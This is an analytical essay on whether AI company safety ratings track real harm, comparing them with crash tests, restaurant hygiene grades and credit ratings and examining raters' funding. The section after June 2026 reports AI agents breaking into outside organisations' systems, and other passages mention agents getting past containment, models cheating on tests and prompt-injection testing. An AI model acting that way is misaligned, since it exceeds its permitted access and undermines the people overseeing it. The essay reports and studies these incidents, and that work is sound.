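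Fresh questions can show whether a model has learned the answers to a known test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) compares models' accuracy on a popular public set of school maths problems with their accuracy on new problems written to match its style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. Many of the leading models did about equally well on both. The same method could show whether a model refuses dangerous requests in general or only those it has seen before. MLCommons' private prompts serve this purpose as long as they stay private.

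Raters can also add indicators once companies have adapted to the old ones. IIHS began to rate passenger-side protection in 2017, which gave carmakers a reason to protect the front passenger as well as the driver. Of the first 13 midsize cars it tested, 10 earned a good rating. The 2016 tests were of SUVs, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much carmakers improved.

New indicators make it harder to compare editions, as the Transparency Index found in 2025. A rater could keep about three-quarters of its indicators fixed, report the trend on those alone and change the rest each year. It could announce the subjects of the new indicators in advance without revealing the exact questions, so that companies could improve in those areas but not tailor their answers. The Future of Life Institute changed very little in its latest edition, which gives companies a stable target.

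### Spot checks and penalties

A rater can discourage false claims by checking only a random sample of a company's claims. Suppose a company makes 37 claims, one for each indicator in the index, and four are false. If the rater checks eight at random, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false claim. With 15 checks, the chance rises to about 89%.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that people behave differently when they expect to be checked. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Benjamin Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages were told beforehand that the government would certainly audit their project, while the usual chance was about 4%. Missing spending fell by eight percentage points in the villages that expected a certain audit, though some money still went missing.

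Outsiders can check some of an AI company's claims without inside access. For example, a rater could test whether the Chinese companies watermark their output by generating 50 images with each company's product and looking for the label. Checking whether a company runs the internal safety tests it describes would need its cooperation or an auditor with access.

A check has more effect if failing it has consequences. Medicare's nursing-home ratings once relied on homes' own staffing reports. In July 2018, Medicare gave almost 1,400 homes its lowest staffing rating because they had too few hours of registered nursing or had not supplied payroll records to show they had enough. A private rater has no legal powers, but when a spot check contradicts a company's claim, it could give the company the lowest grade in that domain and state the reason in the scorecard.

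Raters need to treat weakened promises differently, because punishing every withdrawal would teach companies to promise little or to word their promises too loosely for anyone to show they had broken them. The institute could instead list each company's main commitments from the previous edition beside the grade for its current framework, and mark each one as kept, strengthened, weakened or dropped. Anthropic's row for July 2026 would then have shown a B- and a dropped promise to pause, with a link to the company's explanation. A company that quietly deleted a promise should do worse than one that announced and explained the change. The goals in Anthropic's roadmap would be a good place to start, because the company has promised to report its progress on them and a rater could check its reports.

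## Testing whether better grades go with less harm

Even if a rater checks every claim and catches every attempt to game the ratings, its grades may be unrelated to harm. The way to check is to compare the grades with the harm that follows. Several such comparisons have found that better crash-test ratings go with less harm. Researchers still disagree about whether the same is true of restaurant hygiene grades. No published study seems to have made this comparison for ratings of AI companies.

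### How crash ratings passed

IIHS, the American insurers' institute, grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor after crashing part of the front into a barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h). *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), by IIHS researcher Farmer, compares these grades with driver deaths on American roads. According to IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004), the study used 12 years of records from a federal database of every fatal crash in the country, so carmakers don't choose which deaths are included.

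The most telling comparison was of head-on crashes between two vehicles of a similar type, such as two pickups. Both drivers were in the same crash, so differences in speed or road conditions could not explain why one died and the other lived. After adjusting for vehicle weight and the drivers' age and sex, Farmer estimated that the odds of dying were 74% lower in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor. When a good vehicle hit a poor one and only one driver died, that driver would therefore be in the poor vehicle about four times in five. The estimate was imprecise, with confidence limits of 28% and 91%. The odds of dying were about 45% lower in vehicles with the two middle grades than in poor ones.

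The link weakened as the crashes became less like the test. Across all two-vehicle crashes, the odds were 34% lower in the vehicle rated good, a difference that could have been due to chance. When Farmer counted deaths per registered vehicle in all types of crashes, vehicles rated good generally had lower death rates than those rated poor, but vehicles with middle grades did not always fall in between.

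IIHS later checked its small-overlap test, which hits only the outer quarter of the car's front. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable-rated vehicles and 5% for marginal-rated ones, though the 5% was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect was probably smaller partly because this study covered frontal crashes in general, including many that did not resemble the test.

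### Why the Swedish researchers corrected for weight

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, tested Euro NCAP's star ratings against Swedish police reports of two-car crashes from 1994 to early 2000. They compared each rated car with the other car in the crash. For each star rating, they counted the crashes in which both drivers were killed or severely injured, those in which only the driver of the rated car was, and those in which only the other driver was.

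| Stars | Both drivers | Only the rated car's driver | Only the other driver | Relative risk | After correcting for weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 80 | 91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 68 | 59 | 140 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 | 28 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The relative risk is the number of badly hurt drivers in rated cars divided by the number of badly hurt drivers in the other cars. For three-star cars, it is (68 + 59) ÷ (68 + 140), or 0.61.

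Weight distorts this figure in two ways, because a heavier car protects its own driver better and hits the other car harder. Lie and Tingvall estimated that each 100 kg changes the risk by 7%. The three-star cars averaged 1,450 kg, against 1,297 kg for the cars they collided with. Correcting for the extra harm to the other drivers raises the figure from 0.61 to 0.68, and also correcting for the extra protection of the three-star cars' own drivers raises it to 0.75.

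Before the correction for weight, three-star cars looked safer than four-star ones. After it, cars with more stars looked safer, and the gap between two and three stars was less than half as large. Without the correction, researchers would have mistaken an advantage of heavier cars for an effect of the rating.

Lie and Tingvall estimated that, overall, each extra star went with about a 12% lower risk of death or severe injury. They found no difference in minor injuries. They also warned against taking this as proof that the stars predict how an individual model will perform, since makers who care about safety may do well both in the test and on the road for that reason. A car designed only for the test might not do well on the road.

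A much larger Swedish study, *Developments in car crash safety* (Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, 2019), supports the general result. It used police reports on 202,360 two-car crashes and hospital data on 57,863 injured occupants. Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury, a 40% lower risk of death and a 42% lower risk of permanent impairment. Cars had also improved greatly over the decades. The risk of death in models launched from 2015 to 2018 was 88% lower than in those from the early 1980s, though with a very wide margin of error. A study that compares new five-star cars with old two-star ones therefore has to separate the effect of the rating from the effect of age.

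Even here the link isn't universal. American frontal ratings, for example, have predicted deaths well for passenger cars and poorly for trucks.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display at their entrances. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by about 20%.

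The study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, before and after grading began, and used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison. Suppose that food-related admissions fell by 30% in Los Angeles and 10% elsewhere, while other digestive admissions fell by 3% and 1%. The estimated effect of grading would be (30 − 10) − (3 − 1), or 18 percentage points. Subtracting the 2-point difference in other digestive admissions removes the effect of anything that changed hospital admissions in Los Angeles generally, such as a new insurance rule.

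Nearly 30 places, including New York, South Korea and the United Kingdom, adopted restaurant grades after the finding came out. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report that officials or commentators cited it in 61% of the debates they identified. But nobody rechecked the finding for 16 years, until they did so after running into trouble with the design of their own trial of restaurant grades in Seattle.

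Ho and colleagues reproduced the original result using the original five years of data. They then examined hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were falling well before any restaurant displayed a letter grade. Northern California had no similar outbreak to recover from, so it was a poor comparison.

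Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the same method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed their grading, and found almost the same "effect" there. The original model also assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they dropped that assumption, the effect of grading disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, stood by their conclusion. They found that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but conceded that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the rest of Southern California may have benefited from the Los Angeles rules too, which could happen if, say, restaurant chains cleaned up all their branches.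 But the spillover would have to be about as large as the effect on the graded restaurants, and it could not explain a decline that began years before the rules, so the outbreak is the simpler explanation.

Restaurant grades may still prevent a good deal of illness, even if no one can show it. Ho and colleagues did not challenge the original findings that inspection scores rose and that customers paid attention to the letters. In an earlier version of their paper, they add that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of these hospital admissions, so sounder methods would miss even a large benefit.

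### Does a grade predict the next grade?

A grade that changes at random from one inspection to the next can't predict illness. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten American jurisdictions. In New York, a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean the restaurant would be later. In San Diego, the scores were of little use because nearly every restaurant got an A.

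Some of the noise comes from the inspectors. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes research finding that they cited 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, so the fifth kitchen would get about 12% fewer than if it had been first. They were also harsher just after visiting a dirty kitchen. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers read nine company files each and could easily tire too, or judge a company more harshly after reading a bad file. The institute could give each reviewer the files in a different random order.

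If two independent inspections of the same kitchens correlate at 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement, a single inspection score can be expected to correlate with anything else at no more than 0.5, the square root of 0.25.

By this standard the AI Safety Index does well overall, but mostly because of the wide gap between the top three companies and the rest. Scores for the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions correlate at 0.96. Among the other five companies the correlation is only about 0.14, so their order in December was almost no help in predicting their order in July. Some of the change in order may reflect real change at the companies, such as Meta's improvement. The overall correlation may also be high because most reviewers graded both editions and may have kept their opinions. A better check would be to give the same files to a second panel that hasn't seen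 the first panel's grades.

### What happened after June 2026

In the months after the Future of Life Institute's June cut-off for evidence, reports emerged that agents or models from the four companies with the best grades (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) had entered outside organisations' computer systems.

If four of the nine companies were picked at random, the chance of picking exactly the four with the best grades would be 1 in 126. So if the other five companies had no incidents, a naive test would suggest that better grades go with more harm.

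The main reason not to draw that conclusion is that the companies' models differ in capability. A model has to be good at hacking before it can break into anything, and some of the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, come from companies at the top of the index. Capability distorts this comparison as weight did in the Swedish crashes, except that here it makes the better-graded companies look worse.

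Companies that test more create more opportunities for something to go wrong. A developer that never gives its agents a realistic hacking task will not see one go beyond the limits of the test, and it may not find out how the same agents behave when customers use them.

Disclosure matters just as much. Suppose one company has 10 incidents, detects eight and publishes all eight, while another has 20, detects five and publishes one. The public record would show eight incidents at the first company and one at the second, which actually had twice as many. In the July index, the five companies below Meta all got a D or D- for information sharing, so a lack of published incidents from them is weak evidence that none happened.

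Some of the events happened before the June cut-off but became known only later. The grades could not have predicted events that had already happened, so these are better evidence of how much the raters were missing in June.

These points could explain the incidents whether the index ranks companies correctly or is worthless, so they don't support the grades. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of testing, disclosure or poor safety practice. At most, the incidents show that a C+ does not mean a company can keep its models under control, and the institute never claimed that it did.

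Lawsuits would be no better as a measure. The institute notes that families have sued companies including OpenAI and Google over claims that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. A company with hundreds of millions of users will attract more such lawsuits than one with few, even if its chatbot is safer.

### What a fair test would need

A fair study would list the kinds of incident it will count before counting any. The list might include a model's unauthorised entry into someone else's systems, the theft of model weights, and a death that a court or coroner has linked to a product. People who haven't seen the grades should decide which events qualify. Incidents reported by victims, courts or security firms are preferable to those only the developer could know about, because counting them depends less on the company's openness.

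The study then has to divide harm by use, which could be measured in conversations for chatbots and in hours worked for agents, including work inside the developer's own company. Developers would have to supply these figures, and a rater could use whether they do so as an indicator.

The count of incidents should start when the rater stops collecting evidence and run for a year. The researchers should then wait another year for late disclosures and assign each incident to the date it happened. The grades must also predate the incidents. Grades in the Summer 2026 index already reflect past incidents, so comparing July's grades with the previous year's incidents would partly compare the incidents with themselves.

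Finally, the study has to adjust for capability, which can matter a lot. In an invented example, each company's agents work for 500 million hours in the year, but the better-graded company mostly runs advanced models and the other mostly runs simple ones.

| | Better-graded company | Worse-graded company |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced models | 40 incidents in 400 million hours | 10 incidents in 50 million hours |
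| Rate per 100 million hours | 10 | 20 |
| Simple models | 1 incident in 100 million hours | 9 incidents in 450 million hours |
| Rate per 100 million hours | 1 | 2 |
| Overall rate per 100 million hours | 8.2 | 3.8 |

The better-graded company has half the rate of incidents with each kind of model, but more than twice the rate overall. The adjusted rates are the right ones for judging how carefully the company handles a given model. Judging how much danger the company adds to the world also requires the overall rate, because the company chose to build more powerful models.

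Researchers could avoid some of the adjustment by copying the Swedish method, with businesses in place of two-car crashes. Many businesses use agents from more than one developer. Researchers would need to find enough that give two developers' agents similar work on the same systems. They would then count the businesses that had an incident with only one developer's agents, with only the other's, and with both. This would work for harm to customers, but not for accidents inside the developers' own laboratories.

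The largest obstacle is the small number of incidents and companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% difference in the rate of incidents between two equally used groups of products, a study needs about 250 incidents. If the better group had half the rate, about 75 would be enough. Lie and Tingvall had data on 1,779 crashes with a death or severe injury. Incidents at one company are also not independent, because they can share a cause, so the study is in some ways a comparison of nine companies. With nine, the ranking by grade and the ranking by harm must correlate at about 0.7 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Pooling several editions would help, but only to the extent that companies change between them.

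### Catastrophes that a study cannot wait for

Several of the index's domains concern disasters that have not happened, and researchers would learn little about the grades even from a long period without one. Suppose the nine companies go five years without a catastrophe, which makes 45 company-years. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* trials without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Here that is nearly 7% a year for each company, which would be an appalling risk. Researchers also could not tell whether companies with better grades were safer, because there would be no catastrophes to compare.

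Researchers therefore need to measure something that happens more often than disasters and has the same causes. Near misses are the obvious candidate, such as an agent getting past one layer of containment before the next one stops it. They are useful only if the company looks for them and reports them, and someone has to show that they share causes with disasters. The Swedish stars predicted deaths and severe injuries but not minor injuries, so researchers can't assume that small and large harms go together. For example, a company could be very good at stopping its chatbot from insulting people but very bad at containing an agent.

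Tests by outsiders provide another stand-in for harm. Gray Swan's tracker of AI agents came out months after the institute graded the companies, so it offers a small test of whether the grades predict later results. Among four companies in the index, OpenAI's model cheated least, followed by Anthropic's at 4.1%, according to iAfrica, then xAI's and one of Google's. In July's index the order was Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The two rankings correlate at 0.6, but a random ordering of four companies would do at least as well about one time in five. The result also depends on which test the researcher picks, since another of Google's models came first in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to hidden instructions.

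Audits could check whether companies with good grades actually do what the raters credit them with. An auditor with inside access, such as the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed, could score the same 37 indicators without seeing the panel's grades, and the rater could then compare the two sets of scores. A close match would show that public documents are a good guide to companies' internal practices, but not that those practices prevent disasters.

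A researcher could test whether the grades give people new information by randomly splitting forecasters into two groups and showing the grades to only one. Both groups would then estimate how likely each company is to have a particular kind of incident in the next year. Researchers usually score such forecasts by squaring the error, so lower scores are better. If the incident doesn't happen, a 30% forecast scores 0.09 and a 10% forecast scores 0.01. If the group that saw the grades did no better over a few hundred questions, the grades would have added nothing useful to what forecasters could learn from the news.

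## Who runs the rating, who pays and what follows from a bad grade

Nobody has yet shown that better AI grades are associated with less harm, so readers have to judge a rating partly by who produces it, who pays the rater and who would gain from a wrong grade. Older ratings have four main arrangements, each of which creates a different temptation to grade inaccurately.

| Arrangement | Example | Who pays | Likely bias |
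|---|---|---|---|
| Government scheme | NHTSA stars, EU energy labels | Taxpayers, plus manufacturers who test their own products | Towards whatever the government of the day and its industries can live with |
| Insurers | IIHS crash ratings | Car insurers | Towards anything that cuts claims |
| Paid by the rated | Moody's, Standard & Poor's | Companies that issue bonds | Towards higher grades |
| Nonprofit | Future of Life Institute, SaferAI | Donors | Towards the founders' and donors' view of which dangers matter |

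### Governments and insurers

Taxpayers fund NHTSA's crash tests, so a carmaker that dislikes its star rating can't take its business to another rater. It can still lobby, though, and a government rating depends on who holds office. In May 2025, the Trump administration drew up plans to end Energy Star, a label that dates from 1992.

Under the EU's energy labelling rules, manufacturers measure their own refrigerators and print the resulting class on the label, and national authorities check a sample. The European Commission has estimated that 10 to 25% of products don't fully comply with the rules.

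Car insurers fund IIHS because they pay when people are hurt, which gives them a good reason to want accurate ratings. Their interests still differ a little from drivers' because they don't pay for the extra equipment that makes a car safer and more expensive. IIHS has also tested bumpers for the cost of repairs after slow crashes, which matters more to an insurer than to a driver concerned about surviving a crash.

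Insurers would have a reason to rate AI developers if they had to cover the damage AI causes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, has written a standard for AI agents and offers audits and insurance to firms that meet it. But other insurers have tried to exclude AI losses from their policies, and no insurer could pay for the worst disasters that company ratings cover. Ratings by insurers will probably work first for ordinary business losses.

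### When the rated company pays

Until the early 1970s, investors paid for bond ratings through subscriptions. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In the years between, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid Standard & Poor's for ratings of the same bonds.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Standard & Poor's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. Once it charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A better economy can't explain the change, because it would have lifted Moody's ratings as well. Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. This suggests that it wasn't simply correcting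 ratings that had been too strict.

Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could shop around for the rating agency with the most favourable rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

Several evaluators of AI already depend on the companies they evaluate. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and therefore vulnerable to such dependence. The Youth AI Safety Institute gets part of its money from Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, according to a summary of Daring Fireball's *The Youth AI Safety Institute Has Margrethe Vestager's Backing* (2026). The institute claims editorial independence and keeps its funders' employees off its advisory board. This prevents funders from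 arguing against a bad result in board discussions, but the staff still know which companies fund the institute.

A cap on income from AI developers is a stronger safeguard. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, promises in *We are committed to transparency* to take no more than 10% of its yearly revenue from developers. If it lost all of them as clients, it would still have at least 90% of its revenue.

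Raters don't always favor the companies they work with. Gray Swan has developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, iAfrica reports, but an Nvidia model still did worst in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection.

### Who pays the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute takes no money from AI companies, big technology firms or governments, according to its *Finances* page. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. His 2021 gift brought in around $500 million, according to *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX.

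The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that it received $45.4 million, of which $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes the institute's executive director. The foundation probably holds money from Buterin's gift. The institute spent $46.2 million, more than half of it on grants to other charities. It spent more on marketing and communications ($5.8 million) than on its own staff ($5.0 million).

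With that much in reserve, the institute can risk annoying any company, and even its main donor. BingX reports that Buterin no longer considers himself closely aligned with the institute because it has moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. He has no role in its decisions. But few people outside the institute could make it correct a mistake.

The closest financial link between the index's publisher and a rated company is through Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the publisher's five directors. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic has come first in all four editions of the index. The publisher's finances page covers Tallinn's donations and says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors, but it doesn't mention this investment.

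Outside reviewers set the grades, and there is no sign that the investment affected them. Anthropic's models also did well in Gray Swan's tests of cheating. Elon Musk, who paid for the institute's first grant programme, now owns a company that has an F. Still, the institute should disclose the investment next to the grades so that readers can take the conflict into account.

### Grading companies on the institute's own campaigns

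The Future of Life Institute also campaigns. It became widely known in 2023 for an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* says the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. In the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), its leaders take credit for helping to shape the EU's AI law and, immediately before introducing the first AI Safety Index, write that events "validated our warnings about the inadequacy of voluntary industry commitments".

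An organisation that wants binding laws has a reason to prefer low grades, since a table full of Bs would weaken its case. Credit agencies have the opposite incentive. Acting on this preference would make the grades too harsh for every company, but it wouldn't obviously favour one over another.

A more specific problem is in the information-sharing domain, where one of the ten indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, to last until scientists broadly agree that development can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the institute itself organised the statement. The index's grading sheet describes it as an open letter from a broad coalition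 and doesn't mention the institute's role.

Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, signed the statement and defended it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai is the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of their leaders did. Z.ai got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, so the signature can't have helped its grade there much. But a single indicator in this domain can be worth about 0.07 points overall, and Z.ai is only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Its fifth place could be due to either the signature or its response to the institute's survey, which is another of the domain's ten indicators.

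The institute could reply that a leader's position on superintelligence tells the public something useful, and that reviewers may ignore the indicator. Grading companies on whether they answer the survey is easier to defend, because the answers give outsiders information, while signing a statement mostly shows agreement with the people who wrote it. The institute could keep recording signatures in the grading sheets without asking reviewers to grade them.

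### SaferAI and the framework it helped to write

SaferAI discloses less about its funding. On Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, it says that it can't publish a full list of funders, only that they include institutions and private donors from the wider AI safety field. It adds that it may be able to give more details in private, but that doesn't help someone reading its public ratings.

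SaferAI also works on the rules that companies have to follow. It took part in drafting the EU's code of practice, and the OECD profile of its founder, Siméon Campos, lists him as a technical expert at two standards bodies. This gives it useful expertise, but also means it rates companies against ideas it promotes elsewhere.

SaferAI's clearest conflict of interest is that it helped G42 with its framework, which came third in SaferAI's table. Stelling and colleagues disclose this twice. G42 said in a press release that SaferAI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had helped shape the framework's provisions on governance and risk mitigation. Governance was also G42's best dimension, and without it G42 would drop to fifth.

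G42 could have ranked where it did without any leniency from SaferAI. A company that takes advice from the people who wrote the checklist will probably satisfy more of it, and its framework may be better as a result. But G42's rank doesn't show whether the checklist is any good. SaferAI could have asked an outsider to score G42, or listed it outside the ranking.

### Why the two indices are not independent

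Agreement between the Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's ratings does not count as two separate findings, because the index relies partly on SaferAI's work. The institute borrowed AI Lab Watch's record of safety research and SaferAI's indicators, and it also used evidence that SaferAI supplied, so a passage that SaferAI overlooked could affect both results.

The groups also share a funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grants that twelve evaluators recommended to Jaan Tallinn, the institute's director. Several went to organisations involved in the index.

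| Organisation | Part in the index | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Reviewer Robert Trager leads its work on international governance | $756,000 |
| Encode | Reviewer Sneha Revanur is its founder and president | $516,000 |
| AI Lab Watch | Tracks companies' safety research | $371,000 |
| SaferAI | Supplies indicators and evidence | $311,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Trager is its director | $311,000 |
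| Center for AI Safety | Runs one of the four benchmarks | $289,000 |

These add up to about $2.6 million. Some of the money depended on matching donations, and some grants may not have gone ahead.

The institute says it chose its reviewers for their lack of conflicts of interest, and none of these grants came from a company in the index. Few donors pay for this work, so the same names are bound to recur. A shared funder is more likely to mean shared assumptions, such as how much weight extreme risks deserve, than a conflict of interest. A reader who doubts those assumptions has reason to want a rating from people who don't hold them.

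SaferAI and the institute each have a safeguard that the other could adopt. SaferAI publishes its reasons, so a sceptic can check G42's scores line by line, and the institute has outside reviewers do the grading. The institute could also publish a short statement of each reviewer's funding and positions.

### What a bad grade leads to now

An F from the Future of Life Institute brings bad publicity but has no legal effect. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose latest overall grades from the institute at the time ranged from C to D-.

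Energy grades on refrigerators have greater consequences. The EU has banned the worst classes from sale, and when its member countries subsidize efficient appliances, the subsidies have to target the top two classes that contain a significant number of models.

Laws on AI don't refer to private grades, but they can produce evidence for raters and punish some of the same failings.

| Measure | Status | What it adds |
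|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not yet fully in effect | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding law | Frameworks for the EU's AI Office, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
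| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls and outside assessments that report to the board |

Laws such as SB 53 can make a rating indicator outdated. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. A rater that scores only companies' policies would mark this as a gap, although SB 53 requires OpenAI to report critical safety incidents to California. Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury must be reported within 24 hours.

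The EU has the strongest penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed all of the EU's code of practice for these models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign but still has to obey the law.

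The code doesn't necessarily make companies' frameworks public, because companies send them to the AI Office. Mistral signed the code but has published no framework, so regulators may be able to read a document that the institute's reviewers can't.

Under the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to each set up an internal team to oversee the controls. The Center for AI Safety notes that the companies will also meet regularly to set standards, and that the accord allows the commitments to be turned into law over time. Until then, the companies arrange their own assessors and write their own standards, much as bond issuers chose their own raters.

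Two California bills from 2025 proposed going further in officially recognising private evaluators. SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified companies a stronger defence against lawsuits over harm. It appears to have stalled in a state Senate committee that year. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report their misconduct.

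SB 813 would have given certified AI companies a legal shield, and the history of credit ratings shows the danger of attaching such a benefit to a rating. American rules once limited which bonds many banks and funds could hold, based on their ratings, so issuers needed good ratings whether or not investors believed them. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. A legal shield would create a similar demand for AI certificates, and certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to be lenient. A register like the one in AB 1405 would at least provide some oversight of the certifiers.

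### Official labels that governments considered

In 2020 a group led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Foundation proposed an ethics label for AI modelled on the EU's energy label. It would have graded a system from A to G on six criteria: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The label would not have included an overall grade, so a good grade for privacy could not have made up for a bad one for reliability. Riskier uses would have required better grades.

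The proposal became a technical specification for assessing systems in 2022, but no government made the label compulsory. The European Commission had also raised the idea of a voluntary AI label in a 2020 policy paper. The AI Act instead requires high-risk systems to carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets legal requirements but gives no grade.

In 2024 Singapore announced plans for safety labels on AI apps, which it compared to the labels on medicines. The labels would tell users about an app's risks, limitations and testing. Since then the government has concentrated on guidance and trials for testing AI apps, and it does not appear to have introduced a compulsory label.

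Singapore's cybersecurity label for smart devices is a working model for an AI label. Introduced in 2020, it has four levels, and Wi-Fi routers must have at least the lowest one. For the lower two levels, the maker declares that the device meets the requirements, while an approved laboratory tests devices for the upper two. An AI label could use the same steps and start with one kind of product, such as chatbots for children.

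### One official label or several private ratings

A compulsory label would solve problems that private raters can't. A government can demand documents, punish false statements and make every company take part, including those that ignore a private rater's survey. It can also require the label to appear where people choose the product.

An official test is hard to fix if it measures the wrong thing. From 2014 the EU's label for vacuum cleaners relied on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, began a legal challenge in 2013, arguing that this misled buyers because some machines lose suction as they fill up. An EU court struck down the rules only in November 2018. That took five years, a very long time in AI, whereas a private rater can change a bad indicator in its next edition.

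Governments also have conflicts of interest. The US government buys AI from several of the companies it would grade, and an EU label would have to cover Mistral, the region's only company in the index. A government that sees AI as a race against a rival country may not want to give its own leading developer an F.

Several private ratings protect against one rater's mistakes if they have different funders and use different evidence. But competition for the rated companies' fees can make ratings less accurate. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, took market share from the two leaders, credit ratings rose and became worse at predicting default.

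Governments could require product labels based on narrow, repeatable tests, such as how often a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice. Company grades involve judgements, such as whether a company would halt a risky training run. These are better left to competing raters, supported by laws that force companies to publish the evidence and let approved outsiders inspect it.

The raters would still need money that neither the companies nor a handful of donors control. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan under which a board, not the issuer, would choose who rated certain complex bonds. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and it never took effect. An AI version could charge each developer a fixed fee and let an independent board assign the assessors. Charging each of the nine companies in the index $1 million a year would raise $9 million, nearly twice what the Future of Life Institute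 spent on staff in 2025.
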